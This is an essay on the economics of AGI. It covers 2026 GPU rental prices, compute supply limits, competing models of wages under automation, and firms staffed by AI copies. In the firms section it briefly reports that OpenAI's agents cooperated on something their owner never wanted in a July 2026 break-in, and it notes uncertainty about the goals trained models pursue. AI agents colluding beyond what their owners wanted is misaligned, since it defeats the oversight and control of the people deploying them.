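In the last week of November, SemiAnalysis told clients that prices for Nvidia's AI chips were cooling. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February, had cut the hourly rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers already paid. Anthropic was not renewing its lease on about 50,000 older H200s, and SpaceX was offering them to new tenants at about $5, against a market rate of $6.53. An index of rental deals had fallen 24 percent for the B300 since mid-October. Since early November, it had fallen 16 percent for the H200 and 9 percent for the B200.

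Brokers told The Information (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*) that some AI startups were also quietly trying to rent out servers they had committed to but could not use. McKay (2026), in *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute*, adds that one of these was a well-known company earning tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business.

Weak demand is one explanation for the surplus, and the slowdown in spending supports it. Another is poor allocation, with some firms holding too many servers while others can't find enough, in which case a better resale market would help both. McKay notes that several price indices were still fairly steady in early December, which suggests an allocation problem, though the indices mostly cover specialised cloud companies and leave out the much larger general ones. In the same month as the reports of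 a surplus, The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported that startups selling access to models were finding it harder to get capacity.

Anthropic's return of H200s is poor evidence of falling demand. A GB300 supports far more coding agents than an H200, so a company with access to newer chips has good reason to drop old ones. Anthropic had also recently taken over spare capacity from SpaceX. More supply was coming too, since American rules had just blocked Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which would free those chips for others, and many new Nvidia chips were due in 2027.

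Elon Musk said in early December that rents were falling for small clusters without fast links and rising sharply for large, fast ones (EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026)). His company rents out both, so he has an interest in saying this, but the split is plausible. It would also help anyone hiring copies, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of linked chips, whereas the vLLM team ran the very large Kimi K3 on sixteen. A shortage of large clusters could slow the next model while leaving plenty of chips to run copies of the current one.

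### Could an AGI developer outbid everyone else?

There is a strong argument that AGI would soon run on most of the world's chips, though many estimates of the number of copies assume that a developer runs its AGI only on the chips that trained it. Suppose one company has an AGI that can replace skilled workers in any remote job, and no competitor does. It can earn more revenue from an hour of chip time than any other user, so it can outbid them all for cloud providers' chips. It spends the revenue on renting more chips, which earn more revenue, until it has rented nearly all the chips available. If two companies have AGI, they bid against each other, and the chips run AGI whichever company wins.

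How much the company could bid depends on how much compute each AI worker needs. Milkweed estimated that half an hour on an H100 replaced an hour of human work. An hour on the chip would then replace two hours of work, worth $100 at a wage of $50 an hour. The company could pay more than 30 times October's hourly rent of $2.74 and still make money. But if the first AGI needed 1,000 times as much compute for the same work, an hour on the chip would replace only 10 cents' worth of labour, and the company couldn't match the going rent. The price of AI labour would also fall as copies became common, lowering the most the company could bid.

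Sceptics accept much of this but expect it to take longer. Cloud providers have already promised chips to other customers under long contracts. The AGI company's own customers need time to decide what to buy, and until they do, it has little revenue to bid for chips with. Competition among developers might keep any one of them from getting many extra chips. A company or government might also refuse to put the weights on somebody else's servers, because a thief who copied them would have the AGI too.

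Competition is the weakest of these objections, since it affects whose AGI gets the chips, not whether the chips run AGI. Contracts are a more serious obstacle, but capacity could change hands despite them in 2026. Either side can leave SpaceX's large leases on 90 days' notice, and developers with longer commitments were already subletting. A firm with a five-year lease could make a large profit by passing its chips to an AGI company, so the contract would affect who got the profit more than where the chips ended up. The buyer would pay heavily to get chips quickly. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that commitments of three to six months earn about $40 million a year per megawatt of data-centre power, while five-year contracts earn $9.7 million to $18.7 million.

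Security concerns have not stopped Anthropic from renting a data centre from a direct competitor, though a government might be stricter about an AGI. Slow adoption by customers seems the best reason to expect a delay. Most firms spend very little on AI so far, and they would still have to take an AGI through procurement and security checks and change their habits. Investors could lend against future revenue, but only if they expected it to arrive.

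Epoch AI's estimates of who uses the world's AI compute offer a partial test, and they show that the leading developers had clearly not outbid everyone by the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic then used about 15 to 20 percent of the compute in operation. With xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta included, the total was probably still under half. The rest ran smaller developers' models, recommendation systems for advertising and video, and scientific models, among other things. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute and use much of it for their existing, very profitable businesses.

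Their share was growing, however. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, while the world's grew about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 percent of the world's computing power and these growth rates held for both, they would have 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. Epoch AI also thinks the two companies most likely caused the 30 percent rise in chip rents by May. This roughly fits the bidding argument, applied to companies whose products are valuable but fall well short of AGI. It suggests that chips do move to the highest bidder, but that this takes years at AI's current level of ability. An AGI company with much more revenue per chip could gain share faster, but the data don't show how much faster.

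### What limits the supply of chips

Over a few weeks or months, the world's stock of working chips is nearly fixed. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that new hardware took about three months to install. By late that year it had cut this to weeks, but only for chips already made and buildings that already had power. A developer that suddenly needed more copies would have to rent chips from others, take them from its own research, or get more work out of each chip. If research used 60 percent of its compute and customers used the rest, moving the research share to customers would multiply the number of copies by 2.5 and halt work on the next model.

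Companies can expand every part of the compute supply chain over several years, but each supplier has its own reason for caution. Heim explains that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, can't afford to build a factory that then sits idle, so it hesitates when an AI company asks for 100 times as many chips. TSMC still planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026. Memory makers were short of the clean rooms they need for production, and the few companies able to build them were fully booked. Data centres also need electricity, and makers of gas turbines were facing a surge in orders after a decade of flat sales. Anthropic projected in 2025 that American AI companies would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, about the output of 50 large nuclear reactors. Local opposition may slow construction further, and a growing number of Democrats in Congress want to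 limit where companies can build data centres or pause their construction.

Supply was still growing fast. In June JPMorgan estimated that manufacturers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, up from 10.1 million in 2025. Computing capacity grows faster than chip shipments because each generation of chips is more powerful.

Financing could become the tightest limit on new compute. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that most of CoreWeave's debt carries interest of about 7 percent, but investors now want 15 to 16 percent on its ordinary bonds. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $50 billion. A builder that borrowed all of it would owe $7.5 billion a year in interest at 15 percent, compared with $3.5 billion at 7 percent. The lowest-paying of the five-year contracts that Cape Fear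 Advisors examined would bring in $9.7 billion a year. After interest at 15 percent, that would leave $2.2 billion for electricity, staff and repaying the loan, so the builder would have to charge more or not build. A surplus that frightens lenders in 2026 could therefore lead to a shortage two or three years later.

Epoch AI expects the size of the world economy to eventually limit the growth of AI compute. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, they could keep quadrupling their compute every year only if that spending more than doubled annually. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. An AGI might earn enough to justify the expense, but chip plants and power stations would take years to build. For the first year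 or two, its owner would get most additional copies by using chips that already existed or were on order, and by reducing the compute each copy needed.

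## Economic theory of which work goes to copies and which to people

While chips are scarce, using a copy for one job leaves another undone, and in a market the chips go to whoever will pay the most for them. People may therefore keep work that a copy could do better if the copy can earn more elsewhere. This is an example of comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever gives up the least by doing it. Economists who study AGI accept the principle but disagree about how it would affect wages, mostly because they assume different things will stay scarce as chips become plentiful.

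### One doctor and a growing supply of chips

Smith (2024) makes the best-known optimistic case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Smith accepts that AI may one day beat people at every task, but thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs. In Smith's main example, one unit of compute can produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering or $1,000 in an hour-long doctor's appointment. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. The AI produces five times as much value as the doctor in the appointment, but using it there would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medicine. The human doctor has no alternative work that valuable, so she sees the patient.

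The result depends on how much compute there is. Suppose a town can use 1,000 units of compute a day for engineering and another 4,000 for treating patients, all at Smith's values. It also has 1,000 hours of doctors' time, which can do as much work as 200 units of compute. Once all this work is done, the next best use of a unit earns $50.

| Units of compute a day | What the last unit does | Value of a unit | Value of a doctor's hour |
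|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Engineering | $2,000 | $200 |
| 3,000 | Medicine | $1,000 | $200 |
| 6,000 | The next best use | $50 | $10 |

With 500 units, no copy practises medicine. With 3,000, copies and doctors work side by side, and doctors lose nothing because many patients are still waiting. With 6,000, every patient gets treated, and an hour of a doctor's work is worth only the fifth of a unit it saves. A doctor can still find work, but it pays only $10 an hour unless she is better at something else.

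Smith answers that a society with more AI is richer and spends more, which raises the value of AI's best uses and makes it wasteful to use AI for anything else. For this to hold in the example, new uses worth far more than $50 would have to appear as fast as new chips. That could happen, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee it, because the total value of AI's work can rise while the value of the last unit falls. Smith also expects people in a very rich society to readily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment, which they might do unless a copy offers a better one for $50.

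Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* makes the optimistic case that people are limited by time and AI by compute, and that these limits differ enough to keep people in work. Smith agrees that the argument depends on a limit that applies only to AI. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they lost the competition with cars for city land and people's time. If AI's owners could turn any amount of energy into more AI, they might bid up energy prices until people could not afford food. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that his claim was conditional, and he supported some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres can use.

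### Why a job may not pay enough to live on

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, replies to such arguments that people can always find work if they accept low enough pay, but comparative advantage does not set a minimum for that pay. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car, and that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one.

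Barnett's argument uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage is what one more unit of labour adds to output:

wage = a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ

Barnett defines AGI as a substitute for people in all work, including physical work, so every copy adds to the labour supply, L. With illustrative values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, if copies multiply the labour supply by ten while capital stays the same, the wage falls to 40 percent of its old level. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage returns to its old level.

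Land is harder to increase. If production has exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, a tenfold rise in both labour and capital on the same land lowers the wage to 79 percent of its original level. Technology would have to raise productivity by 26 percent to restore it. Barnett thinks this could happen for many years, since AGI would speed up invention. But he doubts that it can continue forever, because growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹. Once invention slows, wages would fall towards the cost of keeping a worker going, which for an AGI is mostly energy and may be less than the cost of a person's food.

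Barnett guesses a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. People could still live on dividends, welfare or charity, so he is not predicting starvation.

Smith and Barnett both think people would lose if AI competed with them for land and energy without restraint. Smith expects the difficulty of making chips to hold AI back, citing the rule that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years while energy prices have changed little. Barnett expects the limits specific to AI to eventually stop holding it back. In 2026, compute was limited by a shortage of clean rooms, which affected only chipmaking, and by a rush for gas turbines, which affected everyone who uses electricity.

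### Why copies take over essential work

Restrepo models what happens as compute keeps growing. The model uses the same formula as his definition of AGI, in which α is the compute needed to match one unit of human labour. He classifies each type of work by whether the economy can grow without more of it.

Bottleneck work is work that growth depends on. If output grows without limit, either the amount of this work or the value of one more unit of it must also grow without limit. Restrepo's suggested examples are food and energy production, infrastructure maintenance, science and national security. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed and its value limited while the rest of the economy grows. His examples include literature, hospitality, customer support and the work of academic economists.

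In the long run, copies do every kind of bottleneck work. Restrepo's slides, *We Wont Be Missed*, illustrate why with bread and wine. Suppose copies make only bread and people make only wine. As compute grows, bread output rises from 100 loaves a day to 10,000, while wine output stays at 100 barrels a day. An extra barrel is now worth far more than an extra loaf. Eventually it becomes worthwhile to move some compute from bread to wine, however much compute a barrel takes, as long as the amount is finite. People may keep making wine alongside the copies.

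This is consistent with the textbook theory of comparative advantage, which requires only one of two trading countries to specialise. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country often makes both goods, and its costs set the prices. Data centres play the role of the large country in Restrepo's model.

### What a person's hour is worth

Once copies do some of every kind of work, people and compute become interchangeable. If a person does an hour of work that would have taken α units of compute, those units are free for something else, so the hour is worth exactly as much as α extra units. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, the economy's resources then add up to a single total:

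total resources = Q + Σ α(ω) × L(ω)

Here Q is all the compute there is, L(ω) is the human labour spent on work of type ω, and Σ means adding up over all types. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. Output is therefore proportional to the total:

Y = A × (Q + Σ α(ω) × L(ω))

A is now the value of what one more unit of compute produces. Before AGI, production needed both people and computers, so more computers made a worker more valuable. In this formula their contributions add up, so a new data centre raises output without raising what a worker adds to it.

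A wage is therefore A × α, the value of the compute the person saves. If a chip-hour costs $4 and copies need two chip-hours to do an hour of someone's work, that hour is worth $8. No employer would pay $9 when copies could do the work for $8. An employer paying $6 would save $2, so others would offer more until the wage reached $8. If the same person could also do work that takes copies five chip-hours, she could earn $20 an hour by switching to it. People would end up in the jobs that take copies the most compute, which need not be the jobs people find hardest.

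The rule ties wages to chip rents but doesn't determine the level of either. If an hour of human work takes half an H100-hour, as Milkweed estimates, a rent of $4 an hour would make a person's hour worth $2. But chips that could do any job would probably rent for more than today's chips, and wages would rise in proportion.

People may keep doing all supplementary work, because plenty of them do it for less than the compute would cost. Their pay is still capped at that cost, since copies would take over the work if pay rose above it. Restrepo's slides also consider sport and art, where the audience wants a human performer. He doubts that such work is a true bottleneck, since its value varies with culture ("Tom Brady would be a poor Colombian"), and expects it to provide growing incomes for only a few stars.

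Compute grows while the number of people hardly does, so labour's share of income falls towards zero, though this could take a while. Restrepo estimates the brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and that of the world's computers at 10²¹. At the low end, 8 billion brains would equal about 80,000 times the world's current computing capacity, and matching them would take about ten years if capacity tripled every year. The token-based estimates of the compute needed to match a worker are much lower than the brain-based ones, so computing capacity could catch up sooner.

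### Whether workers gain or lose overall

Although labour's share of income shrinks, Restrepo concludes that total wages would be higher with AGI than in an economy with no automation. Suppose 1 percent of workers, with the same mix of skills as everyone else, moved to a zone without AGI and produced things as they did before it. They would earn what they earned then. In an efficient economy, no such move can raise total output, so these workers must already be adding at least as much where they are.

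The argument applies only to workers as a group, so many could lose while others gain. It also fails if production needs something else that is scarce. For example, people in the zone would have to outbid data centres for land. Restrepo concedes this, but points out that wages and land rents together would still rise. This largely reconciles his result with Barnett's, because people who own land could gain while people with only their labour to sell become poorer.

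In a published discussion of the model, Thompson and colleagues object that Restrepo compares full automation with none, whereas the world is already partly automated. Going from partial to full automation may be worse for workers, because wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption of constant returns, because scarce materials such as rare earths could limit production and because people spend more of their money on healthcare, entertainment and education as they get richer. If people prefer human carers and teachers, this shift in spending could keep wages higher than Restrepo's formula implies.

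How suddenly wages change depends on what limits automation. If the limit is compute, copies first take over the tasks that need the least of it, and people move gradually to the others. If the limit is software, a specialist might earn $60 an hour while no machine can do the job, then $8 as soon as one can. Restrepo's slides suggest that science and other especially valuable uses of compute could keep AI out of other jobs for a time, much as engineering does in Smith's example of the doctor.

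Thompson and colleagues think the transition could be slow because compute may not keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Annual gains in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52 percent around 2000 to 4 percent by 2018. They also cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper for many visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year. But their own figures show that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Epoch AI's more recent finding that the price of a given AI performance falls 13-fold a year also suggests a faster transition, at least for work done at a computer.

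### If physical work needs far more compute

Restrepo's conclusions depend on α being finite for all bottleneck work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* instead assumes that no amount of compute can do some essential physical jobs. The paper describes its change as letting physical and mental work have different costs, but Restrepo's model already allows this, because α varies from task to task.

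In the paper's example, output is the square root of mental work multiplied by the square root of physical work. If copies increase mental work a hundredfold and physical work stays the same, output rises tenfold. Physical workers, such as plumbers, receive half of it, so their wages also rise tenfold. Under Restrepo's assumptions, by contrast, their wages would eventually stop rising with output.

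The paper also gives a case in which α is large but finite. An hour of mental work takes 10¹⁴ operations, an hour of physical work takes 10²¹, and compute grows 22 percent a year. Copies can do all the mental work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. Labour's share of income falls from 100 percent to 50, then to zero.

These dates are not usable as forecasts. The paper cites an estimate that the world has 10²² operations per second of AI compute, but the example uses 10²² operations per year, about 30 million times less. The example also has a workforce of only about 500,000 people.

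The gap between the two dates is more informative, because it depends only on how much more compute physical work needs and how fast compute grows. If physical work needs 10 million times more compute, the gap is 81 years when compute grows 22 percent a year, but less than 15 if it triples annually, as Epoch AI estimates it has been doing. The paper's figures for robots and language models are also consistent with a difference of only 100 times, which would take about four years to close at that faster rate. The model leaves out the time needed to build enough robots, which could easily be longer than either of these shorter gaps.

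### Routine work and hard problems

Restrepo treats each kind of work separately, but in most firms people pass difficult cases to somebody who knows more. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model this arrangement. Every job contains a problem of unknown difficulty, and a person with knowledge z can solve a fraction z of such problems. Workers attempt the jobs. When they get stuck, they ask a solver, who spends time h on each request whether or not she knows the answer. One solver can therefore support

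n = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

workers. If workers solve 60 percent of problems alone and each request takes half as long as a job, a solver can support five.

All copies have the same knowledge and can fill either role. Suppose each can solve 60 percent of problems and a finished job is worth $100. Ide and Talamàs assume that there are more copies than people can work with, so some copies work alone. A copy working alone produces an average of $60 per job, so every copy rents for $60 per job. An expert who can solve 90 percent of problems would earn $90 working alone. If she instead takes on the problems that five copies can't solve, the team produces $450. After paying $300 in rent for the copies, she keeps $150.

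Now suppose the copies solve 85 percent of problems, and so know as much as many solvers. A novice who can solve 20 percent earns $20 working alone. One copy has time to advise 2.5 such novices, who then produce $212.50 together. After they jointly pay the copy's rent of $85, each novice keeps $51.

Weaker copies take over routine work and push some people into advising on problems, while stronger copies take over some of that advising and push some people into routine work. The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases. The least knowledgeable gain only if the copies are good enough, because weak copies compete with them for routine work and draw away the best human advisers. People who know exactly as much as a copy always lose, since they can earn no more than it costs to rent one.

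If AI can only give advice, it no longer competes for routine work, so the least knowledgeable people gain the most, but total output is lower because some compute sits idle. Ide and Talamàs use this difference between AI that advises and AI that works by itself to explain conflicting evidence. In studies of AI assistants, such as one in a customer-support centre, beginners improved most. Yet after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employers advertised fewer entry-level office jobs and more executive ones, as their model predicts when AI does routine work by itself. Other changes in the economy could also explain this shift in job advertisements.

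The model depends on the assumption that everyone's knowledge can be measured on a single scale. An expert who ranks above a copy can then solve every problem the copy can, and the copy fails only on harder problems. Real agents don't fit this pattern so neatly. An agent that can analyse company accounts may invent the figures on a scanned bill. A human solver would have to check the easy cases for such mistakes too, because the copy would not always detect when it needed help. The model also requires some people to know more than the copies. If an AGI could solve every problem, copies would have none to pass up to people, and even the most knowledgeable people would be worse off.

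### When worthwhile problems run out

In these examples there is always another job worth doing. Ide and Talamàs also consider an economy with so much compute that copies run out of worthwhile problems. Everyone who knows less than the copies then becomes unemployed, while people who know more still handle the exceptions.

*The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) examines how income depends on which input is scarce. When compute is scarce relative to problems, chips earn rent, and people's time has value because it saves chip time. When problems are scarcer, some chips sit idle and chip rents fall to zero. The income goes to whoever controls the problems, which in practice might be a firm with customers or a hospital with patients. If the law or the technology requires a person in every job, human time is the scarce input. Everyone then has work, and pay becomes more equal because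 free AI help makes knowledge less valuable.

Garicano then lets businesses create new problems for AI to solve. Doing so has what he calls a packaging cost: somebody has to specify the job, supply the data, check the result and make it safe to pay for. The rent left for the compute is

rent = value of the AI's work − packaging cost

Suppose a job is worth $100 and a copy succeeds 80 percent of the time, so its work is worth $80 on average. If packaging a job costs $30, businesses keep creating jobs until compute is scarce again and earns $50 per job. If packaging costs $80 or more, nobody creates new jobs, and copies displace people from the existing ones. Cheaper contracts, better data and faster checks lower the packaging cost, so in this model they would protect workers, even though they also make copies easier to hire.

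The chip surplus of late November 2026 was not a glut of this kind, because even older chips still earned rent.

Garicano uses radiology to show why it matters whether AI can work without a person. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and within a year a model had beaten radiologists on some tests. Demand for radiologists and their pay have since reached record highs. Garicano explains this by noting that scans vary more in practice than in tests, and that liability keeps a person in each job. Better software could handle the variation, but whether liability still requires a person depends on courts, insurers and regulators.

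### Verification as a limit on the whole economy

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* turns one part of Garicano's packaging cost, checking the result, into the main limit on what AI can contribute. It compares the cost of automating a task, which falls as compute and data accumulate, with the cost of verifying the result:

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until mistakes show ÷ expert's experience

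A programming error may show up in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to become apparent. An experienced person can often judge the outcome sooner, though not always more cheaply. For example, if an expert with twice the experience takes half as long to check the work but earns three times the wage, each check costs 50% more.

The two costs divide work into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
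|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: copies do the work and people check it | Runaway risk zone: copies can do the work, but nobody knows how well |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: people do work that others can check | Pure tacit zone: people do work that customers take on trust |

In the model, AI work counts as useful only if people can verify it. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 copies that each do eight hours of human-equivalent work a day, and checking the work takes a person a tenth as long as doing it. Verifying all 8,000 hours would take 100 full-time staff. If the firm has 20, they can verify 1,600 hours, or 20 percent. With 10,000 copies, the same staff can still verify only 1,600 hours, which is 2 percent of the total.

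The firm can still use the work it doesn't verify. According to the paper, competition is likely to push firms to do so, because they keep the savings while customers and the public bear much of the harm. A shortage of checkers may therefore do little to limit how many copies run, but it would widen the gap between how much work the copies appear to do and how much of that work is good.

The supply of checkers could also shrink. Experts learn by doing routine work, so firms that give this work to copies stop training the people who would later check it. The paper cites a study that found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Experienced staff may speed up this loss by recording what they know, since those records can train the next model. The paper suggests replacing apprenticeships with simulated practice, and building better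 tools for summarising what agents did so that each expert can check more.

The conclusion depends on some checking always needing human time, which the paper partly builds into its definitions. Once a check becomes measurable, like a software test, the model counts it as ordinary work that machines can do. The human time spent on checking can therefore fall a lot without ever reaching zero in the model. In the Bun port, for example, more than a million automatic checks let one engineer oversee 64 copies.

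In Restrepo's model, verification is work like any other, and an AGI can do it with enough compute. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* objects that an AI checker is likely to share blind spots with the copies it checks. This is a good reason not to let today's models approve their own work, but a weaker reason to reject an AGI auditor that is as good as a professional and comes from a different developer. Someone would still have to accept liability for the result. If insurers were willing to do that on the basis of an AI audit, the firm with 20 checkers could use all 8,000 hours of its copies' work, and the checkers' wages would fall to the value of the compute they saved.

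## Economic theory of firms staffed by copies

Copies would mostly work inside firms, alongside people or other copies, and the size of those firms would partly determine who still had a job. In 1933 the economist Frank Knight observed that the chance of monopoly profit gives every firm a strong reason to keep expanding. Yet no firm has taken over all production. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, review the explanations economists have since offered for this and suggest that most of them depend on human limitations. If they are right, a firm staffed by copies could grow much larger than any company today.

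### Why firms stop growing

Ronald Coase's 1937 explanation of firm size compares the cost of organising work inside a firm with the cost of buying it from another firm. A company that needs its invoices checked can employ staff or buy the service. Buying means finding a supplier, agreeing on a price, writing a contract and making sure the supplier keeps to it. Employing staff avoids most of that, but the company then has to coordinate them, which gets harder as it grows. Ten auditors who all deal with one another form 45 pairs, while 100 form 4,950. A firm stops growing when organising one more job internally would cost more than buying it.

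Imas and colleagues, in *Organizing Intelligence*, give three reasons why coordinating people gets harder. People have limited attention and memory. They can't put much of what they know into words, so details are lost whenever work changes hands. They also have career interests that may conflict with the firm's. Copies of one model could avoid all three problems, since they can hand over their entire working context and have no careers.

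The point about careers is the least certain. Hadfield and Koh compare training a model to writing an employment contract because neither can cover every situation, so a developer can't be sure what goal a trained model will pursue. Copies may also cooperate well on something their owner never wanted, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 break-in.

### The case for very large firms

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* that most of the usual limits on growth would disappear. He imagines Google staffed entirely by AGIs. The company could run a million copies of an AI as good as its best engineer. It could copy a whole team that had worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Copies of an AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 middle managers, so that one set of judgements guided every product.

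A firm staffed by copies would pay for training only once. Suppose it costs $10 million to teach a model everything about one company's systems. No employer would spend that on a single worker, but across 100,000 copies the cost is $100 each. Copies could therefore have much deeper training than a firm would buy for a person.

Patel also quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, who can't be copied. A firm staffed by copies could open a second firm with the same staff and habits.

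Patel gives his essay a 25 percent chance of being roughly right. His claims about copying workers and spreading the cost of training are fairly safe, because a model's weights are a file that can be copied. His claim about sharing knowledge is much less certain.

### Merging what copies learn

Patel expects a central AI to absorb whatever its copies learn, from customer conversations to engineering decisions, and pass it on with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". He suggests that copies could exchange summaries or internal representations, or that the firm could edit new insights directly into the weights. He offers no evidence that these methods would work across a large company.

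Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025) point out in *Transformative AI and Firms* that machines can, by copying their weights, pass on skills nobody can explain. But copying replaces what the receiving machine knew. Suppose one copy spends a year in purchasing and another in the tax department, and each updates its own weights as it learns. Copying the first set of weights over the second would give the firm two purchasing experts and no tax expert. To get one worker who knows both jobs, the firm would have to combine the two sets of changes, which may have pushed the same weights in different directions.

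A firm could avoid that conflict by keeping one set of weights and retraining it on records of every copy's work, much as Tesla trains its driving software on data from many drivers. Hadfield and Koh think this could favour large firms, since more copies would produce more training data and so improve all the copies. But no copy would benefit from what the others had learned until the next round of training.

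Shared notes are faster, but the copies have to read them. If 10,000 copies each wrote 500 words a day about what they had learned, the notes would come to nearly 7 million tokens a day. Leading models in 2025 could typically take in between 200,000 and a million tokens at once. Copies could search the notes instead, but they would have to know what to look for.

The best method therefore depends partly on how quickly knowledge goes out of date. *The Headless Firm* (2026) treats this speed and the cost of coordination as the two main influences on a firm's structure. Monthly retraining would be frequent enough for most tax rules but not for a supplier's daily prices.

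Even perfectly shared knowledge is useful only if the centre can act on it. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, reply that AI can turn more of this knowledge into data and let a headquarters process more of it. In their model of a company with N branches, central ownership does better than local ownership whenever

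λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

K is the number of branches headquarters can track. λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a local manager's effort, and α is the share of that effort's value that the manager could achieve without headquarters. In a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.5, if headquarters can track only 50 cafés, coordination has to triple the value of local effort to guarantee that central ownership is better. If headquarters can track all 100, an increase of 51 percent is enough.

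Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict that firms will be larger and their local managers less independent. An early example is Mrs. Fields Cookies, which used a computer system in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect exceptions where rare cases leave little data to learn from, where there is no time to consult headquarters, or where privacy law prevents a company from pooling its data. For example, a law firm's copies could hardly use one client's secrets to help that client's competitor.

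### Competence and coordination

Imas and colleagues built a model in which the size of firms depends on how well workers coordinate. They distinguish coordination from competence, which is how good workers are at the tasks themselves. They chose the numbers in their main example to show how the mechanisms work, and stress that the results are not forecasts.

The example has fourteen people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers score the reverse. Two coordinators score 1 at both tasks but are very good at helping others work together. Every firm needs both coding and writing, so its competence L is the harmonic mean of its workers' average scores, which stays low if either score is low:

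L = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ coding + 1 ÷ writing)

A coder working alone has a competence of only 1.8. For a firm of m workers whose average coordination is c,

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m ÷ (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The second factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly in small firms and then levels off. The third is the burden of coordination, which keeps growing with the firm as long as c is below 1. Output per worker peaks at

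best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1

Coders and writers have a coordination score of 0.75, so their best firm size is 1.75 ÷ 0.25 − 1 = 6. Six coders and six writers produce 165.3 units as two firms of six, but 158.9 as one firm of twelve. An AI that coordinates as well as the average of all fourteen people scores about 0.78, which gives a best firm size of about 7.

The best size, where output per worker peaks, does not depend on competence (L), because doubling L doubles output per worker at every size. Better coordination raises the best size from 34 at a score of 0.95 to 174 at 0.99.

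Above a score of 1, output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows. At 1.05, a firm of a million copies would produce about 41 percent more per copy than a firm of a thousand, so it could undercut the smaller firm and take its customers. In a large enough market, one firm ends up with nearly all the sales, but in a small market, the firm runs out of customers before it can benefit much from its size.

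By Ord's estimates of 0.48 to 0.68, today's agents are well below that threshold, but these estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner. Imas and colleagues add that regulation, limited capacity and competition between AI providers would probably prevent a single firm from taking over. Their model assumes that a firm can rent any number of copies at a fixed price. But in 2026, AI companies' demand for chips helped push up chip rents, and a giant firm's demand would raise its own costs in the same way.

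### Different people against identical copies

A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers has an average score of 5 in both coding and writing, so its competence is 5, nearly three times that of any member working alone. Imas and colleagues call this mosaic intelligence. Identical copies gain nothing from it, because a team of them has the same average scores as one copy.

Suppose an AI scores 3 at both tasks. On a test of overall competence taken alone, it would score 3, while every person in the example would score 1.8 or less. But a firm of its copies would still have a competence of 3, and would produce 40 percent less per worker than the balanced human team at the same size and level of coordination. The firm could still outcompete the human team if copies were cheap enough.

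Individual tests also undervalue the coordinators. Coordinators have the lowest competence and would earn 0.70 working alone, but they earn 2.41 in a team because they make everyone else more productive.

This advantage would protect people much better from a moderately capable AI than from an AGI that matches professionals in every field. Such an AGI would score about 9 at both tasks, so a firm of its copies would easily beat the human team's score of 5. The model also allows only one type of AI. In practice, a firm could also have a mix of specialized skills if it trained some copies as coders and others as writers, or combined models from different developers.

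### Four kinds of AI

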